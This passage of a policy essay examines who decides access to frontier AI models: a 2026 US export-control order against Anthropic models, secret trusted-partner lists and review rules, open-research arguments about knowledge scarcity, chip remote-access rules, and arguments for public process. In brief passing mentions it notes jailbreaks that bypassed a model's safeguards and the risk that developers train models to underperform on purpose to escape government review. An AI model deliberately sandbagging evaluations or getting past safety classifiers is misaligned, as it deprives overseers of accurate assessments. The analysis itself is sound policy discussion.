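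The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some support in the public record for the concern about foreign military intelligence, since the models reportedly have offensive abilities. But the firm calls the order's scope unprecedented, because the licence requirement covered every foreign national in the world.

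Using a hosted model also may not count as an export, since the customer never receives the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

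The government could reply that access is enough to copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules treat a similar case differently. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under those rules.

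Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This theory would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. Export law applies most clearly to weights, but a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers rather than ordinary customers. Some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

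Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the law allows.

#### How the government lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption would make the model available to more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and a Commerce spokesman said the department had protected both security and American leadership in AI (Fortune, 2026).

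Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

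Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests. The export control order therefore gave officials some of what the executive order had only invited developers to offer. This supports the claim that a state can make an unwilling company act. But export controls were a crude way to do it. American customers lost access to Fable 5 even though the controls did not formally cover them, and the defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

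### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June it announced the model but, at the government's request, gave access only to about 20 partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration did not cite a statute or issue an order.

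In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It had also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below the critical threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules, though it admitted that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

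OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI could in theory have refused to wait, since the government's request had no legal force. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for refusing a similar request, at least by the government's account. A company in that position has good reason to comply.

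On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had taken over decisions about which companies get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its sources said a new programme called Gold Eagle would centralise these decisions. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would then need government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not provide approvals for AI releases.

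The denial may be narrowly accurate. No law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and under the executive order the government only "collaborates" in choosing partners. But CNBC's report was about who gets a model early, not whether it goes on sale. Officials can have a decisive say over the partner list without formally approving any release.

Google did something similar with less friction. It said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

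Roughly 100 organisations had access as trusted partners by early August, according to De Mooy. The government had not published its criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls the list "industrial policy without accountability", since a bank or software company that can repair its systems months before its competitors also gains a commercial advantage. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place in the programme as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

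Keeping the criteria secret has a security justification, because a hostile intelligence service that knew them could set up a company to match. But an applicant that doesn't know the criteria can't correct a mistake about itself, and outsiders can't check whether the list serves its purpose. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Unless the list is published, outsiders can't tell how many of these organisations are on it. OpenAI's programme also leaves out many applicants, but OpenAI at least publishes the factors it considers.

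### The secret framework

Officials finished the rules for the voluntary review on 1 August, the deadline in the executive order. On 4 August they went through the rules at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would share the details only with companies taking part. The administration was still withholding the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

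Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the tests more informative but leaves less time to fix any problems.

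The framework excludes open models, so the government looks most closely at the models that are easiest to control after release. This is hard to reconcile with the non-proliferation argument, because a review before release is most valuable for a model that the developer can't withdraw afterwards. There are practical arguments for the exclusion, since a voluntary American review can't bind foreign developers, and open-weight models have strong supporters in the United States, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

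Chris McGuire, a specialist in technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. The White House declined to comment to Axios on its decision.

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to do badly and avoid review. The executive order classifies the testing process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the wider framework. De Mooy points out that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The administration has also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, so outsiders cannot see the rules or the results.

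#### Who gains from secrecy

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports smaller developers' complaints that large companies knew the rules while they did not. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, according to Forlini, but officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

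But the large companies also bear most of the burden. They lose time during a review and have to show officials sensitive information, while a small developer whose model is well below the frontier probably faces no review. The large companies' advantage matters most when a small company is about to reach the frontier. They can plan a launch around rules they have read and with officials they already know, while the newcomer can't predict whether the rules will apply to it.

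Discretion can also hurt a large company that is out of favour. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company objected to some military uses of AI, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. When the government issued the June order, it reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, and they lifted the order within three weeks. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the company had been treated fairly.

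The argument for security agencies assumes that people with special knowledge of threats make the decisions, but the Commerce Secretary signed the June order, and a mix of officials handles the reviews. The NSA's director has a defined role in deciding which models the executive order covers, but the year's most forceful action did not go through that process.

### Allied governments

A national security agency protects one country, but AI models and the harm they can do cross borders. The June order treated citizens of allied and hostile countries alike, which raised questions about how it fitted with American efforts to build an AI coalition called Pax Silica. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". In August it was still unclear whether allied governments could become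 trusted partners.

The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, lost its early access to frontier models in September 2026 and regained it in October. When the institute loses access, the British government has less time to prepare for a new model, and the developer and the US government lose a second opinion on the model's safety. Sharing a model more widely before release creates more chances for a leak, but a government testing institute can work under strict security rules. The non-proliferation argument also gives little reason to exclude a close ally that faces the same attackers.

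### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies on the companies to police themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to examine the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether these steps should become law.

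Administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The commitments cover how companies monitor their own models, including whether the models enter computer systems that they shouldn't, but not who may use a model or how the government chooses its trusted partners.

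## The case for open research and the claim that institutions make the scarcity

Advocates of open research don't assume, as supporters of control by developers or security agencies do, that someone has to decide who gets the best models and methods. Some also argue that a gatekeeper seems necessary because frontier know-how is scarce, and that it is scarce mainly because companies and governments keep it that way.

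The argument has four steps:

1. Knowledge is non-rival, so sharing it doesn't use it up.
2. Outsiders lack frontier knowledge because of trade secrecy, contracts, publication rules, the concentration of skilled staff in a few companies, and control over computing power.
3. Companies, courts and governments chose these arrangements.
4. They could choose differently, so anyone who wants to keep a restriction should have to justify it.

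This argument shifts the burden of proof to the companies that restrict access. If frontier knowledge is scarce because a company withholds it, and not because it is naturally scarce like a rare metal, the company owes an explanation to the people it shuts out. The argument doesn't show that withholding it is wrong. Pharmacies also choose to lock up morphine, and they can easily justify it.

Most of the dispute is about the second and third steps, because the barriers have different origins and publication would remove only some of them.

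### Monopoly, enclosure and a research commons

The general theory comes from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano. In *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism* (2014), he argues that some firms' capital now includes exclusive ownership of much of the knowledge used in production. He says that closed science has grown at the expense of open science since 1994, when governments signed TRIPS, a trade agreement on intellectual property. Pagano and Rossi, in *The crash of the knowledge economy* (2009), had already called such rights "super-tariffs" because they raise the cost of investment for countries that hold few of them.

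*Knowledge as a Global Common and the Crisis of the Learning Economy* (Pagano, 2016) describes two tensions. Knowledge is non-rival, but firms appropriate it privately. It is also useful worldwide, but political power is divided among nations, so no government has much reason to provide it for everyone.

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, applies the theory to technology companies. Rikap and Lundvall (2022) argue in *Big tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development* that Google, Amazon and Microsoft hand parts of their research to universities and smaller firms but keep control of the resulting knowledge. They call this pattern knowledge predation, and compare how often the companies do research with others with how often they share ownership of patents. In 2019, between 78% and 87% of the three companies' scientific publications had outside co-authors,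 mostly from universities, according to Menabò di Etica ed Economia's *Il capitalismo dei monopoli intellettuali*.

Unequal ownership of patents shows that a company can publish a great deal and still own most of what matters commercially. The universities didn't necessarily lose out, since their researchers may have received money, data or computing power in return.

A company can also control technology that it doesn't own. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how large companies influence smaller ones through venture capital investments and cloud services. According to Rikap's *Intellectual monopolization*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 65% of the world's cloud computing business and sell technology as "black boxes", which customers can use but not examine. A customer that builds its products on such a service becomes dependent on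 the seller, no matter how many papers the seller publishes.

In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, Katyal, Morten and Dean focus on trade secret law. Their title alludes to the fencing of English common land. As they describe it, AI companies train on data that anyone can read, then use trade secrecy to hide what they took and what they built. Website owners respond with paywalls, stricter terms of service and the Robots Exclusion Protocol, which lets a site list the pages that automated programs should not visit. These measures also keep out researchers and the public.

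Katyal and her co-authors fear an "anticommons", in which so many people hold rights over a resource that nobody can get all the permissions needed to use it. They discuss remedies including a version of copyright's fair use doctrine for trade secrets, which would allow some uses without the owner's consent, and rules requiring companies to disclose where their data came from.

Disclosure would help publishers find out whether a company had used their work, but it might not persuade website owners to remove their barriers. Many put them up because AI companies used their material without permission or payment. They would still have that grievance if every company published a full list of its training data, and for some the list might make it stronger.

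David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker were more sceptical of openness itself in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accepted that people can inspect, reuse and extend an open system. But only a few companies have the computing power, data and staff to build a large model from scratch, and those companies can benefit when outsiders improve the tools they give away. On this view, outsiders without those resources can work on open systems, but the same companies still set the direction of the field.

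Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wanted to supply the resources as well. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, written after Anthropic's reversal over the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, he argued that the problem was less that Anthropic had decided badly than that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do frontier work only by joining one of a few private laboratories.

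Konwinski takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't ask for unconditional openness. He thinks broad participation makes AI safer because more people can find mistakes, as happened in medicine and aviation. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with frontier-scale computing, access to the best models and a mix of public and philanthropic money.

Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them. The comparison works better for know-how than for models. Following an internet protocol costs a newcomer almost nothing, whereas Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. This is presumably why he asks for funding as well as publication.

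### What companies keep back

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI and others built products on it that now compete with Google's. In the China Science Daily article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, 许 (2026) quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla calling the transformer paper a classic cautionary tale for companies. Google had patented some aspects of the technology, but nobody paid Google for them.

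A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. A trade secret requires no publication and lasts as long as the owner keeps it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain in *Old Moats for New Models* that AI companies often prefer secrecy because much AI research may count as an abstract concept, which patent offices won't protect, and because the field moves faster than patent examination. Katyal and her co-authors add that secrecy is cheap because a trade secret needs no registration.

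In AI, weak patents seem to be one reason for the secrecy, which is hard to reconcile with Pagano's theory, in which he blames strong intellectual property rights for closed science. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher quoted in the same Chinese article, contrasts the field with the drug industry, where a company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. Stronger AI patents might lead to more publication, but they would also let the owners stop others from using what they had read. The institutional argument is still right that the law affects how much companies publish, but less legal protection wouldn't necessarily mean more openness.

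Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is a clear example of a company making its own research scarce. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques became harder to publish. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to keep contributing to the wider research community.

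The researchers had written down the methods, and the company chose to wait six months before publishing them, although nothing about the methods required a delay. Six months is also the usual interval between major releases at the Chinese developer Moonshot, so a competitor could learn of a technique a whole model generation late. The six-month figure also leaves out papers that the review stops altogether, and outsiders can't count those.

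Employment contracts restrict what staff can say as well as what they can publish. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that workers at DeepMind in London objected to a non-disparagement agreement, which many had to sign to get their jobs and which forbids them to criticise the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about it. It isn't clear that Google would enforce the clause, or that it legally could. One employee thought its purpose was to intimidate people, which it can do even if it is never enforced. But such a clause mostly hides concerns about a company's conduct, and outsiders would learn little about how to train a model if it were removed.

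Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that companies besides DeepMind were also withholding research they might once have shared, and that this slowed the exchange of ideas.

#### The study of 317 start-ups

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for questioning the reliability of published medical research, and two colleagues tried to measure how much AI companies publish. They studied all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, which suggests that the company led the work.

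Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had never led a paper. The unicorns had led 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. In 2025 they led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide, about 0.1%. A company's valuation had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017), so investors don't seem to reward publication.

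The top 16 companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone received 39.4% of the citations, but only eight of its about 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

These numbers show that many valuable AI companies take little part in scientific publishing. They are weaker evidence that companies are hiding frontier know-how. Most unicorns build products and may have no frontier methods to hide. Google and Meta aren't in the sample because they are public companies. The study also didn't track blog posts and technical reports, which many companies prefer to journals. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results.

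Nearly half of the 2,077 papers reportedly appeared in 2025, which doesn't suggest that start-ups as a group are publishing less than before. But we can't tell from a count of papers whether start-ups are leaving out their most valuable methods. The DeepMind embargo is better evidence about deliberate withholding, though it concerns only one company.

### Skill that papers cannot transfer

Even if every laboratory published all its papers, code and internal notes, a newcomer might still be unable to repeat the work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so.

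The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, though this didn't guarantee success. The scientists who wrote the articles often didn't know which details mattered, such as the length of a particular wire.

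Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers, who described relying on judgement built up through years of design and testing. They argued that if everyone with that judgement retired without training successors, people would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even with the surviving documents. Later countries had to work hard for their first weapons, although they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

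Azoulay and colleagues see something similar in AI. Universities teach the underlying mathematics and computer science, so that knowledge is widely available. But experienced engineers also develop an intuition for choosing a model's design, preparing data and setting up a training run, much of it through trial and error. The economists call this craft knowledge and compare it with early genetic engineering, which for years spread only as fast as its pioneers could take on apprentices, even though the basic science was open to everyone.

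The comparison with lasers and bombs has limits. A training program is a complete set of instructions that a computer can follow exactly, while no article fully describes a piece of laboratory equipment. Researchers can therefore learn from published code some of what a physicist could learn only by visiting another laboratory, but they learn less about how to fix a training run on thousands of chips when it goes wrong for no obvious reason.

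Tacit skill weakens the third step of the argument, because nobody decided that judgement should take years to acquire. Institutions still affect who acquires it, because engineers learn to train frontier models by working on them, and the few companies that build these models decide whom to hire.

Staff move mostly among the same companies. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), according to Nolan. They took whatever they had learned with them. Some other well-known researchers left to found start-ups.

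Secrecy may have encouraged people to leave. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023 but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder notes that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, which may have made the laboratory less attractive to scientists. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public, so the rules can't explain the whole decline. But a company that stops its researchers from publishing a method may later lose both them and the method to a competitor.

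### Control of knowledge and control of other assets

Azoulay and colleagues start from a theory that the economist David Teece published in 1986. An innovator's profits depend on two things. The first is appropriability, meaning how well the firm can control the knowledge behind its product. The second is control of complementary assets, the other things anyone needs to turn that knowledge into something customers will buy. In AI these include:

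- computing power for training
- the ability to run a model for millions of users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring models
- large amounts of non-public data
- feedback from users, which helps to improve the model.

Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominated the synthetic insulin market more than two decades after patents on its formulation expired, because they had the brands, distribution and other complementary assets. Competitors knew what to make but found it hard to sell. Azoulay and colleagues expect something similar in AI. They think secrecy and tacit skill protect the leading companies for now. They expect that knowledge to spread as engineers change jobs, but they think control of complementary assets will keep the market concentrated.

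Azoulay and colleagues make fun of an "openness fetish" among computer scientists who score models for transparency. On Stanford's transparency index, the ten models assessed in 2023 had a median score of 37% and a top score of 54%. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that higher scores would produce more competitors. While planning to train Llama 3, Meta was building a system with 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Anyone can download a Llama model, but Meta decides how to use those chips and therefore how to train the next one.

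This is a serious problem for the view that publication is enough, but less so for the institutional argument as a whole, because companies and governments also decide who gets chips and data. Azoulay and colleagues suggest policies to divide up complementary assets or help others share them, though they expect strong political opposition.

#### Training costs and universities

Estimates of the cost of a frontier model vary with what they include. Bengio and colleagues estimate that each leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while Konwinski's "all-in" figure reaches the billions. The whole effort costs much more than the final training run because it also includes failed experiments, salaries, data and chip purchases. A newcomer has to pay for most of this, so the larger figure is often more relevant to judging who can enter.

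At the price implied by Meta's purchase, about $29,000 per chip, 750 H100s would cost roughly $21 million. That would be a very large purchase for a university department, and Meta's system had more than 450 times as many chips. Konwinski writes that the universities behind many of the breakthroughs in modern AI are "essentially unable" to access state-of-the-art systems. That is overstated if it includes hosted access, since professors can use public models like anyone else, but it is much closer to the truth for training a frontier model or studying its internal workings.

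Some academics get around the gap in equipment by also working for a company. In the study by Ioannidis and his colleagues, 38% of the 1,988 company authors also held a post at a university or research institute. But the company decides which researchers get access to its equipment and may have a say in what they publish.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs do not keep competitors out. Training the best model is enormously expensive, they write, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, because methods and chips keep improving. They also think user feedback matters less than it used to, since developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems in virtual environments that engineers build.

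Advocates of open research cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reported training a well-known model for $294,000. That sum covered only the final stage, which taught an existing model to reason, and excluded the much larger cost of building the existing model. Even so, catching up to the frontier clearly costs less than advancing it. Developers that catch up quickly can't necessarily do frontier research, however. A scientist who wants to study a new ability when it first appears, or to influence how a company develops it, gains little from an affordable copy six months later.

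### The American rule on remote use of chips

Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, but until November 2026 they could rent them. A company in Beijing could pay a data centre in Indonesia, for example, to run its training program without any chips entering China. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this arrangement.

A supplier needs a US licence to send certain chips to some data centres, wherever in the world they are, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a group of chips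 can do. That is about as much as 750 H100 chips provide, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Data centres that share computing resources count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting one training run between them. The rule also applies to chips a data centre already has. An operator needs permission before it starts providing the restricted service. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators that already provide it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the department will consider applications case by case.

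This is an unusually clear example of an institution creating scarcity. The chips in foreign data centres did not change between 18 and 20 November, but renting them to a Chinese company became harder. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from the department's older advice on cloud computing. The department had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

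Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to the Reuters report carried by The Business Times. A person with knowledge of its operations said the company expects its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, because Chinese capacity couldn't make up the shortfall. The same person thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The company has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the new rule applies there too.

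All this is an unnamed source's worst-case forecast, made within days of the rule taking effect. Licences or domestic chips could reduce its impact. Chinese developers also face other obstacles. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, was already late with its GLM-5.5 model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those safeguards mainly affect smaller releases and the later stages of training, whereas limits on computing affect the large first stage that a flagship model needs.

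Some of the scarcity is natural. China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing power for training, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, and no change in American law would let it build new factories quickly. But a Chinese developer with access to chips abroad would feel that shortage much less.

Zhipu says a new design lets its latest model, GLM-5.4, match models with two or three trillion weights, though it has only 750 billion. If that is right, methods can partly replace chips, and a developer with few chips has especially good reason to want its competitors' methods.

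### What publication alone would change

A simple calculation shows how the barriers combine. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company. The outsider's cost of training a model equals the insider's cost multiplied by a factor for unpublished methods and a factor for restricted chips:

C(outsider) = C(insider) × m × k

Suppose an insider can train a certain model for $400 million. An outsider who doesn't know the insider's methods wastes computing on failed attempts and pays twice as much, so m = 2. Assume that lacking the insider's written but unpublished methods multiplies the cost by 1.6, and lacking the tacit skill that only experience can teach multiplies it by 1.25, which together give 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. Restrictions also force the outsider to use slower or more expensive chips, which makes the same training cost 50% more, so k = 1.5.

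| What changes | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Outsider's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 × 1.6 × 1.25 × 1.5 | $1,200 million |
| The insider publishes its methods | 400 × 1.25 × 1.5 | $750 million |
| The government lifts the chip restrictions | 400 × 1.6 × 1.25 | $800 million |
| Both | 400 × 1.25 | $500 million |

Publication alone saves the outsider $450 million. If the government has already lifted the chip restrictions, publication saves only $300 million, because each failed attempt it prevents would have cost less. So those who pay most for computing gain most from published methods.

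Either change alone would let a company with $900 million train the model, but a university group with $20 million couldn't afford it even after both. The model would cost 60 times the group's budget at first, 37.5 times after publication and 25 times after both changes. Even with the insider's skill, the group would need 20 times its budget.

In this example, secrecy and chip restrictions account for $700 million of the $800 million difference between an outsider's costs and an insider's. But even an insider has to spend $400 million, which keeps most people out. Advocates of open research may therefore be right that institutions create most of an outsider's disadvantage, but removing it would not let everyone in.

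Real factors are hard to estimate, partly because nobody outside a company knows how much its secret methods would save. They also may not simply multiply, since a team with unusual chips may need different methods. And if a rule strictly limits the number of chips, the outsider can't train the model at any price.

Releasing a model's weights would spare outsiders the cost of training it but, unlike publishing the methods, wouldn't show them how to build the next model. They would again depend on the insider to release that one.

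### Whether the restrictions can be justified

Even where companies create the scarcity, they may have a good reason. A company may not spend hundreds of millions of dollars to find a method if it expects competitors to copy it at once. Goldstein and Salib make a related point about market power, drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that some monopoly profit can encourage innovation, which is also why patents exist. Pagano replies that too much monopoly over knowledge slows growth. These views can both be right, since the question is how much protection is enough.

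The incentive argument supports temporary secrecy much better than permanent secrecy. If DeepMind can protect its lead with a six-month embargo on its most sensitive papers, other companies would need to explain why they must withhold comparable methods for longer. They might answer that a few months aren't enough to recover the cost of a training run, and they could support this with figures.

Security concerns are harder to address through delay. The argument starts from the fact that sharing knowledge doesn't use it up, which is also why a dangerous method can spread so far once someone publishes it. Some scientists who support openness in general don't want it here. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the journalists covering the start-up study that AI research could speed up the development of models with serious social and safety problems whether companies published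 it or kept it secret. If she is right, neither openness nor secrecy is safe by default, and the case for restricting a method depends on what the method can do.

Konwinski's commons would avoid some of these difficulties by giving independent scientists the means to work at the frontier without requiring every company to publish everything. He admits it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that tighter budgets would lead researchers to safer or more efficient approaches that the companies overlook.

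A commons would still need a gatekeeper. Chips, unlike published methods, cannot be used by everyone at once, so someone would have to choose among applicants and decide which projects were too dangerous to support. The companies that contributed models would probably set conditions of their own. A commons would take these decisions away from a few private companies, but it would need rules for making them and people accountable for the results.

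## The case for deciding by public process

Supporters of a public process ask what gives anyone the right to decide who may use frontier models. They think that neither owning a model nor understanding it is enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Access rules distribute power and risk. A hospital that gets a model for finding software flaws can repair its network sooner than one that doesn't, and patients at both are in danger if an attacker gets the same model.
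2. Most of the people affected never agreed to the rules.
3. Anyone who imposes risks on others without their consent needs the authority to do so, as well as good judgement.
4. Ownership doesn't supply that authority. Owning a lorry doesn't entitle anyone to set the speed limit.
5. Expertise doesn't supply it either. A surgeon who knows which operation would help still needs the patient's consent.
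6. A procedure with published rules can supply it, if the people affected have a say in the rules and can change them.

This argument is about who has the right to decide, and the public could have that right and still decide badly. It also applies when there is no gatekeeper, since a developer that publishes a model's weights exposes others to risks they didn't choose. But it doesn't require a vote on every customer. Carmakers, for example, put pedestrians at risk without asking them, but within limits set by legislatures. The argument therefore supports public rules on access more strongly than public selection of each user.

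Project Glasswing shows why the choice of users is political. Anthropic ranked organisations by a seemingly technical measure, the number of people an attack on them could affect. But because it chose them from more than 15 countries, it also had to decide, at least implicitly, whose infrastructure to protect first. A simpler rule, such as helping trustworthy defenders first, would also be political because people disagree about who is trustworthy. An American company may trust the firms that run services its customers use, while someone in a small country may put more trust in the national cybersecurity agency. If two factions both claim to be a country's government, a developer that helps either is taking sides. Anthropic's staff may make such choices carefully, but nobody outside the company authorised them to make them.

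### Four meanings of democratising AI

Companies often say they are democratising AI when they make it easier to get. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things the phrase can mean:

- Democratising use means that more people can use AI.
- Democratising development means that more people can help to build and study it, for example because developers share models or computing power.
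- Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns, through taxes or through a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits.
- Democratising governance means that the people affected have influence over decisions about the other three.

Democratic governance can conflict with wide access because the public may prefer restrictions. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. It would mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could easily use it to look for new toxins. If citizens voted to limit the tool to approved laboratories, its governance would become more democratic, but fewer people could use it.

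A company can also widen access without asking the public. Stability AI, whose motto was "AI by the people, for the people", let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. But the company alone decided to release the model, and people who worried about faked images of themselves had no say in that decision.

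Seger and colleagues conclude that wide access has no moral value of its own and is good only when it matches the wishes of the people it affects. This conclusion goes too far if it means a majority may restrict whatever it likes. Scientists have some claim to study and publish even when most people would rather they didn't, which is one reason many constitutions protect speech. Seger and colleagues also include constitutional protections for individuals among democratic methods. Supporters of open research can therefore accept a public process and still argue that some restrictions are beyond its powers.

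### Dahl on guardians and Kitcher on research

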